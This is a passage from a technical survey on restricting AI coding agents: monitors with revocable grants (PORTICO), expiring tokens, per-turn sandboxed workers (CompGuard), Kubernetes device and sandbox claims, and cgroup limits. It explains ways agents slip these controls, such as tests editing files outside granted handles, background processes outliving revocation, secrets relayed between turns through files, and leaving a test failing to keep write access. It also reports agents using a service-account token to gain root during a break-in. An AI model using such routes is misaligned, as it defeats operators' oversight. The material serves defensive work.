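Capₜ contains the initial capabilities and those from open grants, and *s*ₜ is the current state of the task. Condition *J* holds if no general prohibition applies, the task is in the right phase, and the permission is either initial or part of an open grant. *V*ₜ is everything the monitor would let the model do at that moment.

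In the timeout example, the change starts in `src/api.py` and has to continue into `src/serialization.py`:

| What the model does | PORTICO's response | What *V*ₜ covers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the task | Offers the initial handles | `api.py`, its test file, and running that test |
| Tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses, because the contract forbids it | No change |
| Requests access to `serialization.py` | Grants it and creates handles | The initial set, plus reading and writing `serialization.py` |
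| Reads and edits `serialization.py` | Allows both | No change |
| Runs the tests, which pass | Closes the grant | The initial set |
| Uses the old `serialization.py` handle again | Refuses, because the handle is stale | No change |

Revocation removes only the model's ability to act on the file through the monitor. The model still retains the file's name and whatever it read from the file.

The agent also has some influence over when a grant closes. In this example, a misled agent could leave a test failing and so keep its write access until the phase ended or a person stepped in.

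### PORTICO with and without revocation

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same turns but never closed a grant:

| Attempt after the grant should have ended | PORTICO | No revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file again, 10 runs | 10 rejected | 10 permitted |
| Forbidden write through the old handle, 6 cases | 0 carried out | 6 carried out |
| Forbidden file change, Git change or network request by a live model, 6 cases | 0 carried out | 6 carried out |

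In the ten rereading runs, both versions completed the task and behaved identically until the grant closed.

The version without revocation had no rule for rejecting old handles, so it always accepted them. The tests confirm that PORTICO's closure works as designed and that closure, not another check, stopped the reuse. They don't measure how often an agent would try to reuse a handle; in the live cases, the model was told to. In a separate run of 14 tasks on real repositories, even an agent with full access did nothing the contracts forbade, so revocation had nothing to prevent.

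The results also depend on the contract. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately changed it to let the model request access to the packaging notes, PORTICO granted that access. The study did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

Closing grants also caused some tasks to fail. In another 42 combinations of real-repository tasks and models, PORTICO completed 31, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and some models did not request a new one. An operator would notice these failures, but a permission that lasts too long usually goes unnoticed until something misuses it.

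PORTICO controls tool calls, and a test run is a single call. In the timeout example, the agent is allowed from the start to edit and run the test file. It could therefore write a test that changes `serialization.py` without requesting a handle. PORTICO relies on a separate sandbox to stop this, and Santos-Grueiro states that PORTICO's guarantees do not cover anything that bypasses the monitor.

### Tokens that expire

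A permission can also end by itself. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose a signed token for tool calls:

*c* = (*t*, *params*, *scope*, *ttl*, *σ*)

Each token names a tool, the parameters the agent may pass to it, and whether the agent may read, write or execute. The token also has a lifetime and the issuer's signature. Before each call, a checker confirms that the agent holds a valid token for the tool, that the token has not expired, and that it permits the arguments and the operation. Acharya and Gupta neither built nor tested the design, and their estimate of less than a millisecond per check comes from reasoning about its parts.

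A PORTICO handle is meaningless without the monitor's records, whereas a signed token contains its own permission, so any checker with the right key can verify it without contacting the issuer. This is convenient when tools run on many machines. But according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a token that services check entirely offline is extremely hard or impossible to revoke before it expires. The alternatives are to ask a central service about each token or to give tokens a lifetime of about five minutes and make agents renew them, both of which add delay.

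*AGENTCAP* (2026) combines a signed token with current records. A gateway that tool calls pass through verifies the token's signature, then checks the records to see whether someone has revoked the token and how many calls remain. An agent can pass on a weaker token. For example, an agent whose token allows 20 test runs until 15:00 could give a helper a token that allows 5 runs until 14:30. But the action and the resource must stay the same, so an agent could not turn access to a directory into access to one file.

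A time limit is also a poor way to restrict a permission to one step. A 30-minute token issued at the start of a two-minute test run stays valid for 28 minutes after the run ends. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) instead limits a permission by goal, phase, resources, types of effect and the number of protected actions allowed. This would suit a harness that can determine in advance that a step needs, say, one upload.

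A process that steals a token can use it until the token expires or is revoked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program presenting the same API key. A stolen token is harder to use if the service also requires proof that the caller holds a private key. But if the agent's shell can read the private key, a hostile install script running under the same account probably can too.

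A revocation also has to reach every checkpoint. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) sent revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers stored the message and confirmed it to the sender, but the researchers had blocked one from passing it on. Its gateways let through 112 of 225 calls, a fraction that reflects how the researchers had divided the calls. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway confirms that it is refusing calls and no forbidden effect follows.

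### Processes that are already running

Acharya and Gupta's checker looks at a token before a call, and PORTICO closes a grant between calls. Neither step stops a process that an earlier call started. For example, if a test opens a file for writing and leaves a helper running in the background, the helper can keep writing through its descriptor after the grant closes, because Linux normally checks permissions when a process opens a file. Santos-Grueiro notes a similar gap for calls in progress. Revocation stops only new calls unless the tool checks the handle again immediately before the call takes effect.

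Harnesses can also report that work has stopped when it hasn't. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) found this in Joshi's own harness, which reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running until it finished.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks. In all six, a tool could still act after the framework had reported the run as cancelled to its caller. Most of these tools ran on worker threads, which the frameworks did not interrupt. Timeouts varied more. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow its timeout to be set on a tool it cannot interrupt, while CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished.

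An operator has three main ways to make revocation reach a running process:

| Method | Effect on the process | What can outlast it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the process tree | It ends, and its descriptors close | Files it wrote, descriptors it passed to other processes, jobs it submitted elsewhere | Unfinished work |
| Send each use through a broker | It keeps running, but its next request fails | Requests already accepted, and anything it can reach without the broker | A delay on every use |
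| Start a fresh worker for each turn | It ends with the turn, and the next worker gets new permissions | The same things as after killing | No background processes between turns |

### Killing the process tree or using a broker

Killing a process takes back every kind of permission it holds, including access to a GPU or an open file. The harness has to find the whole process tree, and because a descendant can leave its process group, a cgroup is a better target than the group. The harness also has to know which processes used which grant. Joshi points out that stopping one turn should end that turn's processes without killing background work from earlier turns.

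Some work continues after the process that started it has exited. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a task that has put a message in a remote queue. Another machine can still act on that message after the task's controller has received confirmation of the cancellation, revoked the task's token and detected that the local process has exited. Zhu and Wang propose a "fence" at each service that refuses anything that depends on the old permission. In their simulated tests, a scheduled action went through when the task was only cancelled, but a fence blocked it. The fence cannot undo work that the service accepted earlier, and if a service provides no reliable evidence, their protocol reports the outcome as indeterminate.

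A fence is one form of broker, a trusted service that performs or forwards each operation after checking that the permission still holds. Sandlock's supervisor acts as a broker when it tightens the network rules of a running sandbox. Khan's SoundGate applies the idea to whole agent frameworks. It checks every action with an outside effect before the action happens, and blocks it if someone has cancelled the run. SoundGate blocked all the violations that Khan had reproduced and added about a millisecond to each write.

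That result holds only if every action passes through the gate. Khan uses the kernel to force network traffic through it, but malicious tools could still use other channels such as shared files. A broker therefore suits web requests and credentials better than ordinary files, which `pytest` and compilers open directly. If the broker opens a file and passes the descriptor to a process, it no longer controls how the process uses that file.

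### CompGuard's fresh workers

A shell under Landlock can never regain a permission it has lost. Shah and Kathrotia's CompGuard (*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping its supervisor outside the restrictions and starting a new worker process for each turn.

In CompGuard, each tool comes with a contract that lists the paths, network domains and environment variables it needs. When the agent calls a tool, the supervisor issues a lease, a short-lived permission based on that contract, and starts a worker with matching Landlock and seccomp restrictions. Only one lease is active at a time. CompGuard also brokers the worker's network traffic through a local proxy that requires a token for that turn.

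When the tool finishes, the supervisor revokes the lease, kills the worker's whole process group or cgroup, and destroys its sandbox. It also removes environment variables such as `LD_PRELOAD` and `PYTHONPATH`, which could otherwise affect the next worker. Creating a worker takes about 1.8 milliseconds, and CompGuard's checks add 0.06 milliseconds, so a new worker is practical even for short commands. Shah and Kathrotia put the start-up time of a microVM at 150 to 450 milliseconds. However, a development server that the agent starts in one turn will no longer be running when the agent runs tests in the next.

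Files survive between turns, so an attacker can use them to combine permissions from different turns. In Shah and Kathrotia's example, a configuration checker may read secret keys but has no network access, while a notifier may use the network but not read the keys. The checker can write the keys to a scratch file and the notifier can send that file out, without either exceeding its permissions. CompGuard therefore also tracks which files and settings contain secrets, much as the label-based monitors do, and checks outgoing data against those records.

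Without protection, an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 79.6 percent of 280 attacks of this kind. With CompGuard, the average rate across the eight types of attack was 0.8 percent, from two partial successes. In one, a worker sent 18 bytes of a marked secret to a local test server just before CompGuard killed the worker. Landlock blocks a forbidden operation before it happens, but if a worker misuses something its lease allows, CompGuard may detect the misuse only afterwards. CompGuard also blocked two of 100 harmless tasks by mistake.

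Shah and Kathrotia criticise leases that exist only at the tool interface, including PORTICO's, because a tool that starts `bash` or `pytest` can act outside them. They did not include PORTICO in their experiments, but their objection applies to the timeout example, where a test can edit `serialization.py` without a handle. CompGuard's usual file rules would not prevent that edit either, because they let workers write to most of the repository.

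A harness could combine the two designs by building each worker's file rules from PORTICO's current set *V*ₜ. Only workers started while the grant was open could write to `serialization.py`, and the harness would kill those workers when the grant closed. A test run in a later worker could not change the file, whatever code the agent had put in the test. Neither study tested this combination.

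## Kubernetes claims on devices, storage and ready-made sandboxes

PORTICO and CompGuard grant permissions for one step or one turn, but a container usually keeps its GPUs and storage volumes for as long as it runs. On a Kubernetes cluster, an operator requests these resources with a claim, which Kubernetes matches to a free device or volume. A newer project uses claims to hand out whole sandboxes. A claim names a resource, as a capability does, but whether it also carries the right to use that resource depends on who can create claims and who can refer to them.

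### Pods, namespaces and roles

Kubernetes keeps a record, called an object, for each thing in a cluster. People and programs control the cluster by creating or changing these objects through its API server. To start an agent, an operator creates a pod object that lists the containers to run. The scheduler picks a machine, called a node, for the pod. A program on that node, the kubelet, then uses the container runtime to start the containers.

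Every pod is in a Kubernetes namespace, which is a group of objects whose names must differ from one another. Administrators use namespaces to divide a cluster between teams and to limit permissions. Unlike a Linux namespace, a Kubernetes namespace doesn't change what a running process can see.

Those permissions usually come from role-based access control (RBAC). A role lists allowed actions on types of object, such as creating pods or reading claims, in one namespace or across the cluster. An administrator binds the role to a person or to a service account, an account for programs. Each pod runs under a service account, and Kubernetes puts a token for that account in the pod's containers unless someone turns this off. Any process that can read the token can use all the account's permissions, so those permissions are ambient authority for everything in the container.

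### From a device class to a GPU in a container

Kubernetes' system for device claims is called dynamic resource allocation (DRA). According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, a GPU reaches a container in six steps:

1. The GPU's driver publishes a list of the devices on each node, with details such as their model and memory.
2. The driver or an administrator creates a DeviceClass, a category of devices that claims can select from.
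3. An operator creates a ResourceClaim, which names a class and can add conditions, such as 64 GiB of memory.
4. The operator creates a pod that refers to the claim. The scheduler looks for a free device that meets the conditions, on a node that can run the pod, and takes the first match.
5. The scheduler records the device in the claim's status, under `allocation`, and adds the pod to a list called `reservedFor`.
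6. The kubelet asks the driver to prepare the device. The driver tells the container runtime which device files to add, and the runtime adds them when it creates the container.

The first five steps only change records. Processes in the container can use the GPU because the runtime puts the GPU's device file in the container and allows it in the container's device rules, as in the Python agent's `config.json`. From then on, the kernel enforces the grant without checking the claim.

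This is a claim for the Python agent, with a pod that uses it:

```
apiVersion: resource.k8s.io/v1
kind: ResourceClaim
metadata:
  name: shared-gpu
  namespace: agents
spec:
  devices:
    requests:
    - name: gpu
      exactly:
        deviceClassName: gpu.nvidia.com
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: agent-a
  namespace: agents
spec:
  resourceClaims:
  - name: gpu                       # a name used only in this pod
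    resourceClaimName: shared-gpu   # the claim above
  containers:
  - name: shell                     # no claims list, so no GPU
    image: agent-shell
  - name: tests
    image: agent-tests
    resources:
      claims:
      - name: gpu
```

The pod refers to the claim once, under `resourceClaims`. Each container that needs the device must also list the claim under its own `claims`, as Kubernetes' *Allocate Devices to Workloads with DRA* explains. Here the tests can use a GPU that the shell can't open. Landlock could not give the shell's child processes access that the shell itself lacks. But the harness has to run `pytest` in the `tests` container, and every process there gets the GPU, including any that a hostile test starts.

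Oracle tried this on its cloud service in October 2025. It deployed a pod with a GPU claim, then removed the container's `claims` list but kept the pod's reference to the claim. In the new container, the command `nvidia-smi`, which lists NVIDIA GPUs, failed with "command not found". The driver normally supplies that program along with the device, so the result suggests the driver added nothing to the container. Oracle did not try to open the device file directly, as a hostile program would.

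### One claim for two agents, or one each

If the second agent's pod, `agent-b`, is in the same namespace and also contains the line `resourceClaimName: shared-gpu`, both pods use the same GPU. To give each agent its own GPU, the operator creates a ResourceClaimTemplate, here called `own-gpu`, containing the same request. Each pod refers to the template with `resourceClaimTemplateName: own-gpu`, and Kubernetes generates a separate claim for each pod.

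| | Both pods name one ResourceClaim | Both pods name one ResourceClaimTemplate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | One, created by the operator | Two, generated by Kubernetes |
| GPUs allocated | One | Two |
| Pods in `reservedFor` | Both, in the same list | One in each claim's list |
| If only one GPU is free | Both pods run | One pod runs and the other waits |
| When a pod ends | The claim remains until someone deletes it | Kubernetes deletes that pod's claim |

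A pod can wait a long time for a device because the scheduler doesn't stop a running pod to free one, even for a pod with higher priority. An idle agent therefore keeps its GPU until its pod ends or someone deletes it.

The shared claim gives both containers the same device files and doesn't limit how much of the GPU each agent uses. On an unpartitioned NVIDIA GPU, each process has its own address space in GPU memory, so one agent's tests can't normally read the other's data. But they can make the other agent's tests fail by filling the memory, or slow those tests down by keeping the processing units busy. Both agents also depend on the same driver, so a bug in it could expose either agent to the other.

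Kubernetes has two finer ways to divide a device, both in beta and on by default since version 1.36. With partitionable devices, the driver advertises several logical devices that draw on the same hardware. In one Kubernetes example, the driver offers two logical devices of 6 GiB each on a GPU with 8 GiB of memory, so the scheduler allocates only one at a time. If the partitions correspond to slices made by NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, the hardware gives each slice its own memory and processing units, which removes most of the interference described above.

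Consumable capacity lets separate claims each take part of one device's capacity. In Kubernetes' example, a claim takes 1G of a network card's 10G of bandwidth. The scheduler refuses any claim that would take the total over 10G, but the driver or the hardware has to hold the pod to its 1G. In seL4, by contrast, the kernel holds each thread to the budget in its scheduling context but doesn't check the total of those budgets.

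### Who may create a claim and who may use it

Roles control who has the right to create a ResourceClaim in a namespace. Kubernetes' *Good practices for Dynamic Resource Allocation as a Cluster Admin* recommends giving this right to the people who deploy pods, and letting only administrators and drivers access device classes and the drivers' device lists. Administrators can add classes that cover fewer devices, according to Google Cloud's *Allocate existing devices to workloads with DRA*. A narrow class restricts only the claims that name it, so an administrator also needs a policy that stops claims from naming the driver's broader class.

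Kubernetes checks only that a pod and the existing claim it uses are in the same namespace. Using the claim requires no separate permission, so anyone who can create pods in `agents` can add one that uses `shared-gpu`.

The same is true of the claims that Kubernetes generates from a template. Other pods can refer to them, although Kubernetes discourages this because the claims disappear with the pod they belong to. A template therefore gives each agent its own GPU only as long as no other pod in the namespace refers to the generated claim, so two agents whose operators don't trust each other need separate namespaces.

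A pod's author can skip the scheduler by naming a node directly, but the kubelet still won't start the pod until its claim has a device, such as a GPU, and a reservation for that pod. If the scheduler has already allocated the claim for another pod, a Kubernetes controller tries to add the missing reservation, which would let the new pod share the device.

The kubelet's check also limited the damage from a flaw in the API server. Zhang reported that an attacker who controlled a node could create pods that referred to claims the node had no right to use (*CVE-2025-4563*, 2025). The API server checked the claims when a node updated a pod's status but not when the node created the pod. Kubernetes rated the flaw 2.7 out of 10. Red Hat proposed 5.9, partly because it thought the attacker could gain access to sensitive devices, but Zhang replied that the kubelet would not start such a pod.

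### Changing a claim's status

The kubelet relies on a claim's status, so a program that can edit the status can interfere with who gets a device. In earlier versions of Kubernetes, one permission, `resourceclaims/status`, covered all of it. Since version 1.36, a program also needs a permission for the particular fields it changes, as Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide* describes:

| Additional permission | Fields it covers | Who needs it |
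|---|---|---|
| `resourceclaims/binding` | The allocated device and the list of pods that may use it | The scheduler, or another program that allocates devices |
| `resourceclaims/driver` | The driver's report on the device | Device drivers |

An administrator can limit the second permission to one driver and, if that driver runs on a single node, to claims associated with that node. With these limits, a compromised driver could falsify reports about its own devices but could not reassign another agent's GPU by editing a claim. Kubernetes' *Harden Dynamic Resource Allocation in Your Cluster* recommends giving each component its own account and role.

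### Administrator access to a device in use

Administrators sometimes need to inspect a GPU while an agent is using it. A request with `adminAccess: true` skips the normal allocation checks and gives access to devices that are already in use. The scheduler doesn't count this request as taking the device, so ordinary claims can still get it.

When Kubernetes 1.31 added this setting, anyone who could create claims could use it unless an administrator had installed a policy against it. Version 1.33 added a restriction from the enhancement proposal *KEP-5018* (2025), and the API server now rejects requests to use the setting unless their namespace has the label `resource.kubernetes.io/admin-access: "true"`. The feature became stable in 1.36.

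The restriction works only if ordinary users cannot label namespaces. If the Python agent's account could add the label and create claims and pods, the agent could open the second agent's GPU. The proposal assumes that administrators will only read from the device, but each driver determines what administrator access allows. Turning the feature off affects only new workloads, and containers that already have administrator access keep it until someone deletes them.

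### Storage claims and access modes

Device claims follow the pattern of an older object, the PersistentVolumeClaim, which requests storage of a given size and type. A pod can use only volume claims in its own namespace. Each claim also lists one or more access modes:

| Access mode | Who can mount the volume |
|---|---|
| ReadWriteOnce | Any number of pods on one node, for reading and writing |
| ReadWriteOncePod | One pod in the whole cluster, for reading and writing |
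| ReadOnlyMany | Pods on many nodes, for reading |
| ReadWriteMany | Pods on many nodes, for reading and writing |

ReadWriteOnce restricts a volume to one node. The two Python agents run on the same node, so both could write to a package cache that uses this mode. ReadWriteOncePod restricts the volume to one pod, so the second agent could not use the cache at all.

Kubernetes uses access modes to find a suitable volume and decide where to mount it. They don't write-protect the volume after mounting, even if the mode is ReadOnlyMany. An operator who wants write protection should set `readOnly: true` on the mount in each container. In the running example, a container for `pip` could mount the cache for writing while the `tests` container mounts it read-only. The kernel enforces these settings for every process in the two containers.

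### Agent Sandbox: claiming a whole sandbox

A harness that creates a new pod for each agent has to wait about a second for the pod to start, according to Kubernetes. Agent Sandbox, a project of the Kubernetes developers, avoids this wait by keeping pods ready. It manages the pods, and a runtime such as gVisor or Kata Containers isolates them. Agent Sandbox's *Overview* gives 1.0.2 as the version to install.

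| Object | What it sets | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxTemplate | Container image, runtime, volumes, devices and network rules | An administrator |
| SandboxWarmPool | Which template to use and how many sandboxes to keep ready | Usually also an administrator |
| SandboxClaim | Which pool to take a sandbox from and when to shut it down | The user, or the program that starts agents |

Agent Sandbox's *Warm Pool Quickstart* calls the template "admin-owned" and the claim "user-facing". Red Hat (2026), which sells its own build of the project, describes the same division between developers and the platform teams that set the security boundaries. In older descriptions, a claim refers to a template, but since the release candidate for version 0.5.0, claims refer to a warm pool.

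The claimant can alter little else. Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* gives these rules:

| Setting | What the claimant may do |
|---|---|
| Shutdown time | Choose any time, or none |
| Labels | Add them under approved prefixes only |
| Environment variables | Nothing by default; the template can allow new ones, or new and changed ones |
| Storage claims | The same three options |
| Image, runtime, devices, network rules | Nothing |

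A claim that adds environment variables or storage can't use a waiting pod, because Kubernetes has to set both before the pod starts. Even allowing only new variables carries some risk. For example, if the template doesn't define `LD_PRELOAD`, a claimant could set it to run their own code inside the sandbox's programs.

Since devices come from the template, an administrator who wants GPUs in a warm pool has to allocate them before any agent needs them. If the template refers to a ResourceClaimTemplate, each waiting sandbox holds its own GPU. If it refers to one ResourceClaim, all the sandboxes in the pool share a device.

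New network rules in a template apply even to sandboxes already in use, so an administrator can cut off a site while an agent keeps working. A new pod specification never changes a running pod. By default, the pool keeps its waiting sandboxes after such a change, so a claimant may still receive one with a device or volume that the administrator has removed from the template. The `Recreate` setting makes the pool replace its waiting sandboxes immediately.

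If an administrator writes no network rules, a sandbox can't connect to internal addresses but can connect to the public internet, so a hostile install script could still send out the source code.

Administrators can make mistakes in templates too. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* provides a policy that makes the API server reject any sandbox that doesn't use gVisor, or that has a service account token, a directory from the host or any Linux capability. If a template breaks the policy, claims on it fail. In the project's tests, the API server accepted a compliant sandbox and rejected 17 others, each with one violation. The policy covers only Sandbox objects, so someone who can create ordinary pods can avoid it.

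The 0.5.0 release candidate also fixed two flaws in how Agent Sandbox's controller identified objects. Users could override labels reserved for the system, which could let them hijack a sandbox. The controller could also take over pods, services and storage claims that had no owner, and it now does so only if they carry a label that permits it. Both flaws resemble the confused deputy problem, because the controller used its broad permissions on objects it recognised by names or labels that someone else could set.

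### Claims against the five tests for a grant

| | ResourceClaim | PersistentVolumeClaim | SandboxClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Yes, for each container | Yes, for each container | Only the pool; the template determines the rest |
| Unforgeable | No, anyone who can create pods in the namespace can use its name | No, for the same reason | No, anyone who can create these claims can name the pool |
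| Attenuable | No, every pod that names it gets the same access | Within a pod, through read-only mounts | No |
| Delegable | No, the recipient needs permission to create pods in the namespace | No, for the same reason | No |
| Revocable | Only by ending the pods that use it | Only by ending the pods that use it | Yes, but the sandbox ends too |

A claim is therefore a name, much like a file name in a directory that a whole team can use. Knowing the name `shared-gpu` doesn't give anyone access to the device. Access comes from permissions in the namespace, so anyone who can create pods there can use the claim without being given it. The file descriptor that a test process gets when it opens the GPU's device file is closer to a capability.

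Revocation is the weakest part of claims. Nobody can edit a ResourceClaim's request after creating it, so taking a GPU from the Python agent means deleting its pod and losing any work in progress. An administrator can also put a taint on the device, a mark that makes Kubernetes delete every pod using it. But a claim can state that it tolerates certain taints, or all of them, and Kubernetes then doesn't delete its pods for those taints. Taints suit broken hardware, which everyone wants to stop using. If an agent is misbehaving, the administrator should delete its pod and prevent the agent from creating another.

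### What the agent's service account should not be able to do

An agent that runs commands in a pod rarely needs to contact the API server, so the safest service account for it has no permissions and no token in the container for an attacker to use. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, OpenAI's agents used such a token to become root on a Kubernetes node when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

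Agent Sandbox leaves the token out unless the template asks for it. In an ordinary pod, the operator has to set `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. If an agent's job does involve managing the cluster, its account should still lack these rights wherever possible:

| Right | What the agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Create pods, or jobs and deployments that create them | Use any device claim, volume claim or service account in the namespace |
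| Run commands in other pods | Use everything those pods can use |
| Create device claims | Request more GPUs for any pods it can start |
| Change a claim's status | Interfere with which pod gets which device |
| Label namespaces | Allow administrator access to devices in use |
| Create taint rules | Evict other agents from their GPUs |
| Create SandboxClaims or change templates | Start more sandboxes, or weaken the next ones |
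| Read secrets, create tokens or change roles | Gain another account's permissions |

The right to create pods is the hardest to take away from an agent, because the agent may have good reasons to want a second container or a larger GPU. A program outside the sandbox can make these requests on the agent's behalf. Agent Sandbox describes this arrangement for Anthropic's Managed Agents, where Anthropic runs the model and the customer's cluster runs the tool calls. A dispatcher in the cluster claims a sandbox from the warm pool, and the worker that runs the model's commands is not involved in the claim. The dispatcher could become a confused deputy if it accepted a pod specification from the agent, so it should let the agent choose only from a short list of pools.

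## Dividing memory, processor time and process counts among tool calls

The Python agent's `config.json` puts its container in a control group, `/agents/a`, but sets no limits on memory, processor time or the number of processes. A test that fills the machine's memory could therefore make the second agent's tests fail too. An operator could set one limit for the whole container, but the resources an agent needs change with every command, so a limit that suits `pytest` is far too loose for `git status`.

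### How limits nest

Each control group has a directory, and an administrator sets its limits by writing to files there. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, the kernel's guide to the current version of cgroups, describes what happens when a group reaches each limit:

| File | Example | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.high` | `2G` | The kernel slows the group's processes and tries hard to take memory back, but kills nothing |
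| `memory.max` | `3G` | If the kernel cannot free enough memory, it kills a process in the group, or the whole group if `memory.oom.group` is set |
| `cpu.max` | `200000 100000` | The processes wait for the next period; here they may use 200 ms of processor time in every 100 ms, or two full cores |
| `pids.max` | `200` | `fork` and `clone` fail with `EAGAIN` |

A process is subject to the limits of its own group and of every group above it. If `agents/a` has a `memory.max` of 4 GB and a group inside it has 6 GB, the inner group gets at most 4 GB, minus whatever the agent's other processes use. The limits of child groups may also add up to more than the parent's limit. A limit therefore caps what a group can use but reserves nothing for it, unlike the blocks of memory that a manager hands out in seL4.

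The process limit counts threads as well as processes, unlike Sandlock's supervisor, so a test runner with many threads can reach it sooner than expected. It has to be separate from the memory limit because a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself, is likely to use up the available process numbers before it runs out of memory.

Ordinary agents' memory use is also a poor guide to how many processes they start. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks on the same eleven coding tasks and found a correlation of only 0.13 between peak memory and the number of subprocesses. MetaGPT made 117.2 exec calls per tool call, while CAMEL made 3.0. Many of those programs may run one after another, though, and `pids.max` limits only how many processes and threads exist at once. An operator can read the highest number so far from `pids.peak` and set the limit somewhat above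 it.

### Letting an agent divide its own budget

An administrator can let another account divide a group's resources among child groups. The account gets write access to the group's directory and to the files for moving processes and turning on controls for child groups, but not to the files that set the group's own limits. It can then create `agents/a/shell` and `agents/a/tests` and set limits for each, while the overall limits for `agents/a` stay the same. A group that divides memory among its children can't contain processes itself, so the harness and the shell need a child group of their own.

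DeepSeek's sandbox platform applies the same rule to a whole cluster. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an authorised agent can create a subproject of its own project and give it part of the parent's quota, but never more than the parent has.

To move a process between groups, an ordinary account needs write access to the `cgroup.procs` file of the destination and to that of the nearest group above both. For an account that controls `agents/a`, this has different results in two cases:

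| Move | Nearest group above both | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From `a/tests` to `b/tests` | `agents` | Refused |
| From `a/tests` to `a/shell` | `agents/a` | Allowed |

Delegation therefore protects the second agent from the first, but it doesn't keep a test in its own group. If the tests run under the account that controls `agents/a`, a hostile test can move to a group with looser limits or raise the limits of its own group. Memory stays charged to the group where a process first used it, so the test could also use up one group's memory limit, then move to another group and do the same there.

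A trusted process outside the sandbox should therefore create the cgroups, and the account that runs the agent's commands should have no write access to them. Alternatively, each tool call can have its own cgroup namespace. If the system uses the `nsdelegate` mount option, the kernel prevents a process from moving itself out of its namespace or changing the limits on the namespace's root cgroup.

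### Starting a process inside its group

A harness can start a command in its own group and then move it, but any memory the command has already used stays charged to the old group, and any children it has already created stay there too.

Since version 5.7, Linux has been able to avoid this by creating the child directly in a chosen group. The caller passes `clone3` the `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP` flag and an open descriptor for the group's directory, as Linux man-pages' *clone(2)* (2025) describes. Brauner, in *clone3*, the kernel change that added the flag, explains that limits then apply from the moment the process exists. This also has much less overhead than moving the process, which needs a system-wide lock. If the group is frozen, the child starts frozen, so a supervisor can finish its preparations before any of the command's code runs.

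Like a pidfd, the descriptor only identifies its target, and the kernel still checks whether the caller's account may write to the group. The harness also has to call `clone3` from outside the sandbox, since many seccomp filters block it.

### How much memory coding agents use

Zheng and colleagues developed AgentCgroup after measuring how much an agent's needs change during a task. They ran Claude Code 144 times without resource limits, and the agent software itself used about 185 MB of memory. Tests, installations and other tool calls typically raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two, and the highest peaks reached 2 to 4 GB. In the most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB.

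For a machine with 128 GB of memory, their capacity sum is:

- If every agent reserves 4 GB, 128 / 4 = 32 agents fit.
- If every agent reserves 2 GB, 128 / 2 = 64 agents fit.
- The agent software for 64 agents needs 64 × 185 MB, or about 12 GB. The other 116 GB is there for bursts.
- At an average of 13.2 percent of a core each, 64 agents use about 8.4 of the machine's 24 cores, or 35 percent.

Memory therefore runs out long before processor time does. Processor use was also low in DeepSeek's production sandboxes, about 90 percent of which used no more than 5 percent of the processor time they had requested.

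A single memory limit for the whole container works poorly for the medical imaging task. With the limit set to the task's peak memory use, 31 such agents would fit on the machine, and each would leave about 93 percent of its memory unused on average. With the limit set to the task's average use, 484 would fit, but the kernel would kill processes in each container at the first large test. If it killed the agent software, the agent would also lose the conversation so far. A container-wide `memory.high` avoids these kills, but the kernel may then take memory from the agent software as well as from the test.

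Past runs don't help an operator much in choosing a limit. Peak memory varied twentyfold between tasks, from 197 MB to 4 GB. Hong found that the choice of framework explained 53 percent of the variance in peak memory and the task explained only 4 percent, but Hong's eleven tasks may have been too few to include any very demanding ones.

### One group for each tool call

AgentCgroup replaces the single limit with a child group for each tool call. A wrapper around `bash` intercepts every `bash -c` command, creates a group, moves the command into it and removes the group when the command ends. This needs no change to the agent, but it misses commands sent to a `bash` process that is already running, which is how Anthropic's sample harness sends them. The wrapper also can't remove a group while a background process is still in it. Writing to the group's `cgroup.kill` file kills every process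 in it, including any that are forking.

The second part of the design runs inside the kernel, where an eBPF program delays memory requests from low-priority groups when memory runs short. If that isn't enough, the design calls for freezing those groups rather than killing them, because killing an agent is so disruptive. The prototype needed kernel patches that were still under review.

Zheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary program would respond too late because it needs tens of milliseconds to notice a shortage and change a limit. Their measurements make this less clear. Bursts of memory use lasted one to two seconds and grew by at most 3 GB per second, so a 50 ms delay would add at most about 150 MB, which a controller could keep in reserve.

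### The 29 percent reduction in delay

To test the kernel part, Zheng and colleagues replayed three recorded memory traces at 50 times their original speed. One was a high-priority session and two were low-priority sessions with `memory.high` set to 400 MB. They compared AgentCgroup with no isolation at all:

| Memory for all three | Without isolation | With AgentCgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 MB, less than their combined peak of about 1,233 MB | The kernel killed one low-priority process | All three finished |
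| 1,300 MB | 95 percent of the high-priority session's memory requests took at most 70.97 ms | At most 50.14 ms, or 29 percent less |

The 29 percent is thus a reduction in the delay for the slowest memory requests, and is little evidence of how much sooner an agent would finish its task. The test gave each session one group, so it didn't measure the benefit of separate groups for tool calls. It also didn't compare AgentCgroup with ordinary cgroup settings such as `memory.low`, which protects a group's memory when others need more, so some of the gain may not require eBPF.

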